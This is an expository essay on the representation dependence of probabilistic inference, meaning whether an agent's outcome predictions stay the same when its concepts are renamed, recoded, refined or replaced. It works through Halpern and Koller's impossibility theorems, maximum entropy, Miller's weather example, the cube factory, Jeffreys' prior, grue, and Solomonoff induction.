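# Robustness of an Agent's Outcome Predictions to Redefinition of Its Concepts

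## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To act well, it has to predict what its actions will bring about, and it uses concepts to make those predictions. A doctor predicts the course of an illness from a diagnosis, and a sailor predicts tomorrow's weather from fronts and pressure. Both could have used other concepts. Doctors can split one disease into two, rename a disease, or replace a whole classification scheme with a better one. The question is when an agent's outcome predictions are robust to redefining its concepts in such ways, meaning that what it expects of the things it cares about stays the same.

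Researchers in several fields have arrived at this question separately. Computer scientists call it representation dependence. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* studies reasoning systems that give different answers when the same situation is described in different ways. Philosophers of science encountered the question when they tried to say how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. In work on artificial agents, the worry is about goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that adopts a new description of the world when its goal refers to objects in the old one.

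A room with a lamp and a door illustrates the terms. The agent's *world-model* describes the states the room can be in and how the room changes, and the agent uses it to make predictions. The world-model's *vocabulary* is its set of basic concepts, here "lamp on" (L) and "door open" (D). Its *ontology* is the set of things and states that can exist according to the world-model: one lamp, one door, and the four combinations of on or off with open or closed. An *event* is a set of these states. For example, "door open" is the event containing the two states in which the door is open.

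Before it looks into the room, the agent gives L a probability of 0.8 and D a probability of 0.6. These probabilities, held before it sees the evidence, are its *prior*. The agent treats L and D as independent, meaning that news about one would not change its probability for the other, so it can multiply them to give "lamp on and door open" a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An *outcome* is an event in the world to which the agent gives a value, whatever words describe it. This agent wants the lamp to burn, and "lamp on" is only its way of referring to that. Its *utility function* assigns numerical values to outcomes, which it uses to rank them. If a lit lamp is worth 1 and a dark one 0, the agent's expected utility (the average value, weighted by probability) is 0.8.

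### Five ways to change a concept

The mildest change is *renaming*, which swaps labels one for one and changes nothing else. *Fundamental Uncertainty* gives the example of a fizzy drink that English speakers call "soda", "pop" or "coke" depending on where they live. Nobody expects the drink to taste different under another name, and few would defend an agent whose forecasts changed with its labels. De Blanc's first requirement for a good map between two world-models is that the labels of the states make no difference.

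*Recoding* goes further by having the agent describe the same possibilities with different basic concepts. The philosopher David Miller devised a well-known example, discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness. Ordinary weather talk uses the basic concepts hot, rainy and windy. Miller defines "minnesotan" as hot if and only if rainy, and "arizonan" as hot if and only if windy. Someone who uses only hot, minnesotan and arizonan can still describe every state of the weather that we can. The definitions work equally well in reverse, since rainy can be defined as hot if and only if minnesotan. Although the new words look contrived, logic alone gives no reason to treat one set as basic and the other as derived.

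*Refinement* splits one concept into several, and *coarsening* is the reverse. In Halpern and Koller's example, an agent with the concept "colorful" might later divide it into red, blue and green. The agent can still express the old concept as "red or blue or green", and it can now also distinguish between the three colors.

In a *replacement*, the agent adopts a new world-model without being given a translation from the old one. De Blanc imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to a quantum world-model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious which states satisfy its goal.

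Finally, in a *shift of meaning*, a word stays the same but the event it refers to changes. "Pants" means outerwear to an American and underwear to a Briton. This is the reverse of renaming, and it is easy to overlook because the sentences look the same as before.

### The invariance test

Renaming, recoding and refinement each come with a *translation*, a map f that takes each event in the old vocabulary to the same event in the new one. Halpern and Koller require f to respect the logic of events, so f(S or T) must be f(S) or f(T), and f(not S) must be not f(S). They also require f to be faithful, meaning that S is contained in T exactly when f(S) is contained in f(T).

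The second condition prevents a translation from adding information unnoticed. Suppose someone translated both "lamp on" and "door open" as "room in use". The state with the lamp on and the door closed would then have no counterpart, even though the agent had given it a probability of 0.32 and has seen nothing to rule it out. The agent would in effect have learned, from the translation alone, that the lamp is on exactly when the door is open.

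With a faithful translation in hand, the test is one line. Write μ for the old probabilities and ν for the new ones. The agent's predictions have the property of *invariance* if

μ(S) = ν(f(S))

for every old event S. In words, an event keeps its probability when the agent describes it in the new vocabulary.

We can recode the room by keeping L and replacing D with M, which stands for "the lamp is on if and only if the door is open". M is true when the lamp is on and the door open, or when the lamp is off and the door closed, so its probability is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. This recoding has the same form as Miller's and is symmetrical in the same way, because "door open" translates as "L if and only if M". The last two columns of the table give the probabilities of an agent that carries its old numbers across and of one that recalculates them by a method described below.

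| State of the room | Old description | New description | Carried across | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, door open | L, D | L, M | 0.48 | 0.448 |
| Lamp on, door closed | L, not D | L, not M | 0.32 | 0.352 |
| Lamp off, door open | not L, D | not L, not M | 0.12 | 0.088 |
| Lamp off, door closed | not L, not D | not L, M | 0.08 | 0.112 |

The agent that carries its numbers across gets 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6 for the open door, as before. L and D were independent, but L and M are not, since M has probability 0.6 if the lamp is on and 0.4 if it is off. The agent has to carry over this dependence, which is easy to lose.

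A match of this kind persists when the agent learns new evidence. If the agent learns that the lamp is off, its probability for the open door becomes 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 in either vocabulary. Halpern and Koller show more generally that if two sets of probabilities correspond under a faithful translation, they still correspond after the agent conditions the first on an event and the second on that event's translation.

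They also prove that a faithful translation always allows a match, whatever the old probabilities were. There is exactly one match under renaming or recoding, and there are many under refinement. If "colorful" had probability 0.7, then the probabilities of red, blue and green must add up to 0.7, but the old world-model doesn't determine how to divide it. The agent needs further beliefs to choose a split, but its old predictions don't change whichever split it picks.

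So an agent's predictions are automatically invariant when it uses a known translation to convert its probabilities to the new concepts. Halpern and Koller give the example of someone with definite beliefs about where an object lies, who would write one prior in Cartesian coordinates and a different but corresponding prior in polar coordinates. Problems arise when the agent derives its probabilities from the vocabulary itself, does not know the translation, or has a goal defined by a word rather than by the event it described.

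### When the vocabulary generates the probabilities

Suppose the agent keeps only the probability of each basic concept on its own (the marginals), 0.8 for L and 0.56 for M, and rebuilds the rest of the table by assuming that its basic concepts are independent. This can be reasonable because a full table for thirty yes-or-no concepts has over a billion entries, while the marginals are only thirty numbers.

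The rebuilt probability that lamp and M are both true is 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448. The probability that both are false is 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088. The door is open in exactly these two cases, so its probability is now 0.536, down from 0.6. The probability changed because the agent applied the same assumption, independence of basic concepts, to a different pair of concepts, without any new evidence or arithmetic error.

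Recoding need not do damage by itself. Maximum entropy, another common way to fill in missing probabilities, picks the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what the agent knows. The logician Jeff Paris showed, as Halpern and Koller report, that this rule gives the same answers whenever the states of the two descriptions match one for one. Paris calls this requirement the renaming principle, though it also covers many recodings, including the one from the lamp and the door, which has four states on each side. An agent that used maximum entropy and translated everything it knew, writing the 0.6 for the door as 0.6 for "L if and only if M", would get its old table back. The damage in the example came from discarding that piece of knowledge and keeping the 0.56 for M in its place.

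Maximum entropy is less robust to refinement, because refinement changes the number of states. Halpern and Koller consider an agent that knows nothing about an object. If its only concept is "colorful", maximum entropy gives that concept probability 1/2. If its concepts are red, blue and green, each of which may be true or false, there are eight combinations. At least one color is present in seven of them, so the rule gives "red or blue or green" probability 7/8, even though the agent is equally ignorant in both cases. The rule can be repaired for particular families of translations, but Halpern and Koller prove that no rule that assumes independence by default can be invariant under every faithful translation.

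Miller built his weather example to show the same weakness in another quantity. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it will be rainy and windy but not hot, and a second says it will be none of the three. Counted in ordinary concepts, the first forecaster makes one mistake and the second makes three. Counted in hot, minnesotan and arizonan, the first makes three mistakes and the second makes one. The choice of vocabulary doesn't affect which forecasts are true, but it does affect how the false ones rank, because the count uses basic concepts as its units. *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example* (Paris and Vencovska, 2017) works out exactly which rearrangements of the possible states such a translation can produce. It then suggests that rational principles for assigning probability should also survive translation.

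### Three strengths of the test

An agent may not need all of its predictions to stay the same when its concepts are redefined. The strictest version of the test requires every event to keep its probability. A weaker version requires this only of the outcomes the agent values, and the weakest requires only that the agent choose the same action as before. An agent that passes the strictest version also passes the other two, provided that its values are translated into the new vocabulary in the same way as its probabilities. Passing either of the other two does not guarantee passing the strictest.

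The rebuilt table fails the strict version because the door's probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.536. But L was a basic concept before and after, and its probability is still 0.8. An agent that cares only about the lamp therefore passes the test for valued outcomes so far.

Whether the changed prediction changes what the agent does depends on its alternatives. Suppose it has to deliver a parcel and can either try the door or take the back stairs, which work 50 per cent of the time. The agent chooses the door whether it uses its old probability of 0.6 or its rebuilt one of 0.536. If the stairs work 55 per cent of the time, it chooses the door with the old probability and the stairs with the rebuilt one.

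The weaker versions are also less stable. Suppose the agent that cares only about the lamp sees that the door is open. With the probabilities it carried across, it still gives the lamp 0.8. With the rebuilt ones, it gives 0.448 divided by 0.536, or about 0.84, because the rebuilt table contains a connection between lamp and door for which the agent never had evidence. So an agent can pass the test for valued outcomes and then fail it after its next observation. Anyone who publishes forecasts for readers with unknown goals has a further reason to want the strict version, since any event may matter to some reader.

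### Unknown translations and words that shift

The discussion so far has assumed that the translation f is given. After a replacement the agent has no f, so it cannot check the equation μ(S) = ν(f(S)). De Blanc proposes using the structure of the two models to construct a map from the new states to the old ones, then applying the old utility function through that map. Whether such a map finds the right events is a separate problem from whether probabilities stay the same once the events are matched.

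Some philosophers, including Pavel Tichý in his reply to Miller, doubt that a translation exists even where the definitions seem to provide one. Two possible states of the weather can be called adjacent if they differ in just one basic condition, as "hot, rainy and windy" and "not hot, but rainy and windy" do. When both are translated into Miller's vocabulary, they differ in all three conditions, so they are no longer adjacent. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are adjacent to it, then at least one of the two translations must be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this would be a large commitment, since classical mechanics based on mass and position and classical mechanics based on mass and momentum might no longer count as two forms of one theory.

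The reply seems to have limited force for predictions about outcomes. The probability that the door is open is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is open, and that sum does not depend on which states are neighbors. The reply matters more for an agent that reasons by similarity and expects neighboring states to behave alike.

A shift of meaning can cause a problem in the agent's goal even when the translation is fully known. Suppose the agent stores its goal as the sentence "lamp on", and a revision of its concepts makes these words stand for M. The predicted success of the same sentence falls from 0.8 to 0.56, although nothing in the room has changed and the agent's probability that the lamp is burning is still 0.8. Someone who checked only the agent's probabilities for events would find no error.

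The agent's behavior would reveal the shift. Suppose the agent can work the light switch and sees that the door is closed. It turns the lamp on under its original goal but off under the shifted one, because M is true when the lamp is off and the door is closed. After turning the lamp off, it records "lamp on" as achieved.

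## Why predictions drawn from a vocabulary cannot survive every redefinition

An agent keeps its predictions when it translates probabilities that it already has. Often, though, it has only a few facts and must fill in the remaining probabilities by a rule, which then works on the vocabulary as well as on the facts. The best-defended rule of this kind is maximum entropy. The entropy of an assignment of probabilities μ is

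H(μ) = −Σ μ(x) log μ(x),

where the sum runs over the states x. It is greatest when all states are equally likely, so an agent that maximizes it assumes as little as possible beyond the facts. Paris and Vencovska proved in 1990, as Halpern and Koller report, that no other rule for choosing a single assignment satisfies a certain list of reasonable principles. One of these is that information about an unrelated subject should make no difference.

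Under this rule the probability of "colorful" rose from 1/2 to 7/8 when the agent divided the concept into three colors. A second example from Halpern and Koller is harder to dismiss, because both vocabularies look natural. An agent knows only that half of all birds fly, and it wants to know how likely some creature is to be a bird. If its basic concepts are "bird" and "fly", there are four states. Giving each a probability of 1/4 already makes half of the birds fly, so the rule assigns those probabilities, and the creature is a bird with probability 1/2. If the basic concepts are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three states: flying bird, flightless bird and non-bird. Giving each 1/3 also fits the fact, but the probability of a bird is now 2/3. The results differ because the first vocabulary divides non-birds into two states and the second keeps them in one.

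The center-of-mass rule, which averages over all probability assignments that fit the facts, is even more sensitive to vocabulary than maximum entropy. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, describes a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.6, the permitted value closest to even chances. The center-of-mass rule gives 0.75, which Jaeger considers arguably more intuitive. But if the agent adds the concept "quarter", without learning whether the coin is one, the rule averages over assignments to four states instead of two, and the probability of heads falls to about 0.73.

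### What independence from the vocabulary would require

Halpern and Koller define inference rules in general so that they can ask whether any rule could avoid this. A *knowledge base* is a set of constraints on probabilities, such as "half of all birds fly". Let A be the set of all probability assignments that satisfy it. An *inference procedure* I selects a subset of A, written I(A), which is empty only if A is empty. The agent then accepts whatever is true in every selected assignment. Maximum entropy typically selects one assignment. Logical *entailment* is the most cautious procedure. It selects all of A, so the agent accepts only what follows with certainty from the knowledge base. Given only that half of all birds fly, the agent can conclude only that the probability that a creature is a bird lies between 0 and 1.

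Halpern and Koller call a translation an *embedding*, and only faithful ones count, since the others add information. For example, translating "flying bird" as "bird and fly" is not faithful if the old list of states includes a flying bird that isn't a bird, because no state in the new vocabulary corresponds to it. The translation becomes faithful once the agent removes that impossible state from the list.

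A procedure is *representation independent* if, under every faithful embedding, the agent draws a conclusion from a knowledge base exactly when it would draw the translated conclusion from the translated knowledge base.

Halpern and Koller also define a stricter property, *robustness*, for cases where the agent keeps its old concepts and adds a constraint that links them to new ones. The constraint is conservative if it rules out no assignment of probabilities to the old concepts that the knowledge base allowed. A procedure is robust if adding a conservative constraint never changes its conclusions about the old concepts. Every robust procedure is "essentially entailment" (Theorem 3.4). If the agent concludes that a probability lies strictly between α and β, then its knowledge already entailed that the probability was at least α and at most β, so the procedure can add only that it equals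 neither endpoint.

The case where the agent knows nothing illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a robust procedure gives an unknown object probability 1/2 of being colorful. Now suppose there are three such objects, and at most one of them is colorful. Under this constraint, each object's probability of being colorful, considered alone, can still be anything from 0 to 1. The agent must therefore still give probability 1/2 to each of three mutually exclusive events, for a total of 3/2, which exceeds the maximum of 1.

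One could reply that the definition is at fault. An agent that thinks each object has an even chance of being colorful learns something from "at most one is colorful", even if this leaves the possibilities for each object open. Halpern and Koller call the definition "deceptively strong" and put more weight on representation independence, which is weaker.

### The argument from three colors

Let a be the probability that an agent with no knowledge gives to "colorful", and suppose that its procedure is representation independent. The new vocabulary has four states that exclude one another: red, blue, green and colorless. One faithful translation takes "colorful" to "red or blue or green". Another takes "colorful" to "red" and "colorless" to the remaining three states. It may be a strange thing to do, but it respects the logic of events, and so do the corresponding translations to "blue" and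 to "green". The agent's knowledge was empty and stays empty under all four. It must therefore give probability a to red, to blue, to green and to the union of the three, and since the probabilities of exclusive events add up,

a = a + a + a = 3a.

Only a = 0 satisfies this equation. But if "colorful" has probability 0, then "colorless" has probability 1. A translation that takes "colorless" to "red" would then give red probability 1, so no value of a works.

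Answering with a range of probabilities doesn't help much. If the agent concludes that the probability of "colorful" is at least 0.1, we can give it a vocabulary with eleven mutually exclusive colors, each a possible translation of "colorful". Each color would then need a probability of at least 0.1, so the total would be at least 1.1, more than the maximum of 1. An upper limit below 1 fails too, because it implies a lower limit above 0 on "colorless", and the same argument applies.

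Theorem 4.11 extends the argument to every knowledge base that consists of certainties, meaning statements that some event has probability 1. With such a knowledge base, a representation-independent procedure is again essentially entailment. An agent using it can conclude only that an event is certain, impossible, or has a probability somewhere between 0 and 1. In a language that can count objects, "90 per cent of the birds here fly" is a certainty about the local birds, so the agent cannot conclude from it that the next bird has a 90 per cent chance of flying. In the early 1960s, the philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to defend a method of induction by appealing to a requirement much like representation independence. According to Halpern and Koller, their results show that even his revised method cannot meet that requirement.

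The theorem does not extend to all knowledge bases, and two procedures illustrate its limits. The first takes a set of certainties and adds only that whatever they leave open has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This is slightly stronger than entailment, which also allows 0 and 1, but it is still "essentially" entailment. Under the second procedure, an agent that knows only that P(S) is at least 1/4 concludes that P(S) is at least 1/3, and in every other case it sticks to entailment. Nobody has a reason to draw this conclusion, but the procedure is representation independent for finite sets of states, because a translation changes the event S but not the number 1/4. Halpern and Koller claimed a broader theorem in 1995 and withdrew it after Jaeger constructed a similar counterexample.

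That exception is of little use, because by Theorem 4.16 a representation-independent procedure also cannot assume independence by default. Default independence means that if everything an agent knows concerns one subject, it treats events in that subject as independent of events in any other. A simplified version of the proof uses only two coins and a die.

Suppose the agent knows that the first coin lands heads with a probability p between 1/3 and 2/3, and knows nothing about the second coin, whose probability of heads is q. If it treats the coins as independent, the probability that they match is

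pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, both at least 1/3, so the probability of a match is also at least 1/3, whatever q is. We now replace the second coin with a four-sided die. We can translate "the coins match" as "the die shows 1" and leave the first coin unchanged. "The second coin lands heads" then becomes "the first coin lands heads if and only if the die shows 1", a recoding of the same form as the one for the lamp and the door. Three more translations use the faces 2, 3 and 4 in the same way. All four are faithful, and none changes what the agent knows about the first coin. An agent whose conclusions held under all four translations would have to give each face a probability of at least 1/3, for an impossible total of at least 4/3.

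### Whether a vocabulary carries information

One response is to accept that predictions depend on the choice of vocabulary. Halpern and Koller point out that this choice encodes the designer's bias about the world, and that machine learning researchers have long considered some bias necessary for learning from evidence. According to Jaeger, Paris and Vencovska hold that the choice between one concept and two is itself relevant information.

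In Jaeger's example, an agent knows only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9, and maximum entropy gives it a probability of 0.5. If the agent's vocabulary has "plant life" and "animal life" instead of "life", the same method gives 0.75 for the same event. The bias view is somewhat plausible when a well-informed person chose the words, since someone who asks about plants and animals separately may have a reason to. It is much less plausible if the agent inherited its words from terrestrial biology, which has many names for living things because there are many living things on Earth.

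Halpern and Koller object to defending every effect of vocabulary as legitimate bias. Suppose one agent has sensors for temperature and motion, another has sensors for color and distance, and each builds its vocabulary around its sensors. Neither has observed anything yet, but both can talk about the distance to a certain tree. If vocabulary is legitimate bias, they may reach different conclusions about the tree simply because their sensors differ. They would also have to change their minds if they swapped sensors, still without having observed anything. A defender of bias could answer that whoever installed a distance sensor probably expected distances worth measuring, but that would be evidence about the designer's expectations, which an agent could take into account in any vocabulary.

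Still, there are faithful translations that no one should have to respect. Suppose an agent's vocabulary has the predicate Q and the name d, and a second vocabulary adds a hundred more names. A translation could turn "x is Q" into "x is Q, and so is everything with one of the hundred names". "Something is Q" then becomes a statement about a hundred named things. Since all hundred names might belong to one object, nothing new follows by logic, and the translation is faithful. But an agent in a small world could reasonably become more confident that d is Q. Halpern and Koller take this as a sign that faithfulness lets in too much. However, they doubt that a better definition would save representation independence, because the translations in the color argument are natural.

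Jaeger tries to keep invariance under all translations by letting the agent's knowledge, rather than its vocabulary, determine the states. The agent looks for the coarsest partition in which it can still express everything it knows. In the Mars example, that partition is "life" and "no life", however many kinds of life the agent's vocabulary distinguishes. The agent applies maximum entropy to those two cells and assigns life a probability of 0.5 in both vocabularies.

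The method is less precise, because the agent can no longer give a single number for plant life, only a range from 0 to 0.5. It also makes the estimate for life jump. The estimate is 0.5 whether the agent knows that the probability of life is at most 0.9 or at most 0.999, but with no limit at all, the partition has just one cell and the agent has no estimate, as Theorem 4.11 requires. Jaeger's partial defense is that stating a limit introduces "life" as a concept that the agent has to account for. But then the estimate again depends on which concepts someone happened to mention, and a limit of 0.999 is hardly informative enough to move an agent from no opinion to 0.5.

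### Choosing which redefinitions to survive

Halpern and Koller prefer to give up some of the translations. An agent may want the same conclusions whether it says "colorful" or "red or blue or green", without wanting them to survive a translation of "red" as "sparrow". Their remedy starts with a prior, or a set of priors, for each vocabulary. When the agent learns a certainty, it conditions on it in the usual way. When it learns a constraint that is not a certainty, it moves to the assignment μ′ that satisfies the constraint and is closest to its old assignment μ, as measured by *relative entropy*:

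KL(μ′‖μ) = Σ μ′(x) log(μ′(x)/μ(x)).

Suppose an agent starts with probability 1/2 for "colorful" and 1/2 for "colorless". In the finer vocabulary it starts with 1/6 each for red, blue and green and 1/2 for colorless, so the two priors correspond. It then learns that objects of this kind are colorful with probability 0.7. In the coarse vocabulary it moves to 0.7 and 0.3. In the fine one it moves to about 0.233 for each color, which again totals 0.7, and 0.3 for colorless. This agreement holds in general, because changing the proportions among red, blue and green would add to the relative entropy without helping to satisfy the constraint.

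So if the priors correspond under a translation, all later conclusions correspond as well. Halpern and Koller also prove the converse in their Theorem 6.9, so the procedure is invariant under a faithful translation exactly when the priors correspond under it. The agent in the example is protected against the refinement of "colorful" into three colors, but not against the translation of "colorful" as "red", because it gives "colorful" a probability of 1/2 and "red" 1/6. It avoids the equation a = 3a because it lacks this second protection.

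The same theorem explains maximum entropy, which amounts to starting with equal probabilities for all states in every vocabulary. The priors for the old and new vocabularies correspond if and only if the translation splits every old state into the same number of new ones. Splitting "colorful" into three states therefore changes the answer if "colorless" is left whole, but not if "colorless" is also split into three.

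An agent can keep default independence if it doesn't require its conclusions to survive every translation. Suppose it sorts its concepts into groups, such as colors and bird species, and starts with the set of all priors that make the groups independent. By Theorem 6.11, its conclusions survive any faithful translation that works within each group separately, and any reordering of the groups. They may not survive a recoding that mixes groups, such as the one with the coins and the die. Because the agent starts with a set of priors, it can conclude that color and species are independent without assigning a specific probability to either.

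The mathematics does not determine which class of translations to allow, and Halpern and Koller leave that choice to the person who sets up the system, who is supposed to know that red is a kind of color and a sparrow is not. If that person admits every faithful translation, the agent must start with every prior that treats nothing as certain or impossible, and its inferences are again limited to near-entailment. If the class is too small, some harmless redefinition will change the predictions. An agent that revises its own concepts would have to choose the class itself, presumably based on what it already believes about the world.

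### The cube factory

Philosophers usually discuss the problem in terms of the *principle of indifference*, the rule that an agent with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give them equal probability. Bas van Fraassen's best-known objection to it is about a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. How likely is it that the next cube has an edge under 1 cm? Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, gives two of the possible answers. If we use length, which runs from 0 to 2 cm, the answer is 1/2. If we use volume, which runs from 0 to 8 cubic centimeters, the answer is 1/8, because a cube with a 1 cm edge has a volume of 1 cubic centimeter. A third answer, 1/4, comes from using the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 4 square centimeters. According to Schwarz, the difficulty is explaining which possibilities are similar enough to deserve equal probabilities.

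None of this troubles an agent that already has definite beliefs about length. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over lengths l from 0 to 2, with density 1/2. For the volume v = l³, the rule for changing variables gives

p(v) = p(l) · |dl/dv| = 1/(6v^(2/3)).

This density is much higher for small volumes than for large ones, and it correctly puts probability 1/2 on volumes below 1. The conflict arises only if the agent applies the principle again to volume and gives volume a flat density too.

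Using intervals of probability doesn't fix the principle either. Suppose the agent gives the same interval to any two possibilities it has no reason to choose between. "Edge under 1 cm" and "edge over 1 cm" then share an interval. "Edge under 1 cm" is the same event as "volume under 1", so it also shares its interval with each of the other seven equal ranges of volume. But "edge over 1 cm" is the union of those seven ranges. If the interval's lower end is c, the union's lower end must be at least 7c. The union has the same interval, so its lower end is also c, which means c must be 0. The upper end must then be 1, and the agent has no opinion at all, as with the colors.

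*The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* treats the principle's validity as undecided. It argues that a proper statement of the principle would be a set of constraints on all the probability spaces that describe the same events, and that no one has proved that such a set exists or that it can't. Theorem 4.11 seems to narrow the options considerably. If the constraints yield definite probabilities from a list of states alone, they cannot hold under every faithful translation. Any workable version would have to apply to fewer descriptions or use more information than the list contains.

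### Jeffreys' prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that does draw on more. It applies when an agent wants to estimate an unknown quantity θ, such as the length of an edge, from data x that it has yet to collect. The agent needs a *likelihood* p(x|θ), which gives the probability of each possible result for each value of θ. From this it calculates the *Fisher information*,

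J(θ) = E[(∂ log p(x|θ)/∂θ)²],

where E is the average over possible results if θ is the true value. J(θ) is large where a small change in θ would make a big difference to the data. Jeffreys' prior has a density proportional to the square root of J(θ).

Now let the agent describe the same quantity by φ, a smooth one-to-one function of θ, as volume is of length. By the chain rule,

∂ log p/∂φ = (∂ log p/∂θ) · (dθ/dφ).

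Squaring and averaging gives J(φ) = J(θ) · (dθ/dφ)², and taking square roots gives

√J(φ) = √J(θ) · |dθ/dφ|.

The factor |dθ/dφ| is the one that the rule for changing variables requires, so an agent that calculates the prior in terms of volume gets the same result as an agent that calculates it in terms of length and then translates. The color argument does not apply here, because a translation that moved probability to a different event would have to move the likelihood with it.

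The invariance thus comes from the likelihood, which in the cube factory depends on how the agent will measure the cubes. Suppose it will measure the edge with a ruler whose typical error is the same number of millimeters for every cube. Then J is constant for length, the prior is flat in length, and the chance of an edge under 1 cm is 1/2. If it will instead measure the volume by displacing water, with the same typical error for every cube, then J is constant for volume and the chance is 1/8. Neither answer changes when the agent switches between length, area and volume. But two agents who have measured nothing will disagree about the next cube if one plans to use a ruler and the other a measuring jug, which is very close to the objection about the tree.

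Statisticians have raised a related objection, that Jeffreys' prior depends on the plan for when to stop collecting data. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses, including the last. If the agent had planned to make 10 tosses, Jeffreys' prior for the probability of heads θ is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2), and the agent then gives heads on the next toss a probability of about 0.32. If it had planned to toss until the third head, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2), and the probability is about 0.29. Many Bayesians hold that the agent should draw the same conclusion from the same tosses under either plan.

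Sometimes the rule gives no probabilities until the agent has some data. If the agent's error in measuring an edge is a fixed percentage of the edge's length l, the prior is proportional to 1/l. The area under that curve between 0 and 2 cm is infinite, so the agent cannot scale it to 1 or use it to answer the question about the next cube.

Jeffreys himself departed from his general rule when several quantities were unknown. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². Jeffreys preferred 1/σ, which he got by applying the rule to the mean and the standard deviation separately and multiplying the two priors. This method remains consistent if either quantity is redefined on its own, such as by replacing the standard deviation with its square. It fails if the agent describes the spread as a percentage of the mean, because that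 concept combines the two quantities.

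## Whether evidence cancels the choice of concepts

An agent has to start from some vocabulary, and the choice may matter only at first. Two people with different priors often reach similar beliefs once they have seen enough of the same data. Whether this happens depends on the kind of data, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with an example about emeralds.

Let t be some future time, and assume that every emerald is either green or blue. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. "Bleen" is the same with the colors swapped. No stone changes color at t. As with Miller's weather words, the definitions also work in reverse. An emerald is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. The recoding has the same form as the one for the lamp and the door, because "grue" means "green if and only if examined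 before t". Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colors for every emerald first examined after t.

### Two learners and one emerald

Laplace's rule of succession puts numbers on the disagreement. Suppose a learner starts out thinking that the proportion of green emeralds could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. It then gives any particular sequence of s green and f blue emeralds a probability of s!f!/(s + f + 1)!, a formula that appears in Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. To get the chance that the next emerald is green, we divide the probability of the sequence with one more green emerald by the probability of the sequence so far. The result is

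(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

After 100 green emeralds and no blue ones, this learner gives the next emerald a 101/102 chance of being green. A second learner uses the same rule but counts grue and bleen emeralds. It has seen 100 grue ones, so it gives the next emerald a 101/102 chance of being grue. If that emerald is the first one examined after t, "grue" means blue, so the second learner gives it only a 1/102 chance of being green.

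A cautious agent could avoid choosing by giving each learner a weight of 1/2. After each observation, by Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds between the learners by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that observation. Before t, green and grue emeralds are the same stones, so the ratio is always 1 and the weights stay at 1/2. The first emerald after t changes the odds by a factor of 101.

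| Evidence so far | Green learner: next is green | Grue learner: next is green | Mixture: next is green | Weight on green learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 green emeralds before t | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One more green emerald, after t | 0.990 | 0.019 | 0.981 | 0.990 |

(In each row, the next emerald is one that comes to light after t.)

The evidence before t makes the disagreement worse. The learners agreed about later emeralds before they had seen any, but after seeing a million green emeralds they would be almost certain of opposite predictions. Only an observation that is more probable under one vocabulary than under its rival can correct a vocabulary, and a single such observation can do more than any number that are equally probable under both.

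Waiting until t solves the problem only for the version of grue defined by that date. There is a version for every date, and at any moment the evidence has tested only those whose date has passed. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched in our language, and others have argued that it is more natural, but both answers rely on something other than evidence to choose a vocabulary. An agent that wants to rely on evidence alone has to give every version some weight in advance.

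### A prior over all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does this for every pattern a computer can produce. The agent writes its observations as a string of bits, such as 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one. It also picks a *reference machine*, a universal computer that can run any program and imitate any other computer. The prior probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

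where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs that only add unnecessary bits to a shorter one. This is the chance of getting x by feeding the machine coin tosses as its program. To predict, the agent divides as before: the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

The agent gives most of the probability to patterns with short programs. Suppose it has seen n ones in a row. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the probability it gives to a zero next is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. The agent therefore considers a break in the pattern more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million is easier to specify. Similarly, it gives every version of grue some probability, but gives more to those with simple dates.

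Which dates are simple depends on the machine, whose built-in operations serve as basic concepts. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how large this effect can be. On an ordinary machine, a string of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print this string when its program is "0" and, when the program starts with "1", run the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is also universal, but on it the string has a probability of more than 1/2.

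### What a foreign machine costs

Still, two universal machines can't disagree without limit. Machine U can run any program written for machine V if we put a translator in front of it. If the translator is c bits long, each program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer, so for every string x

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x).

The constant c depends on the two machines and not on x. The same argument proves the invariance theorem, which states that the *Kolmogorov complexity* of anything, meaning the length of its shortest program, rises by at most c when we move from V to U. The vocabulary can therefore still change the predictions, but the theorem limits the size of the change.

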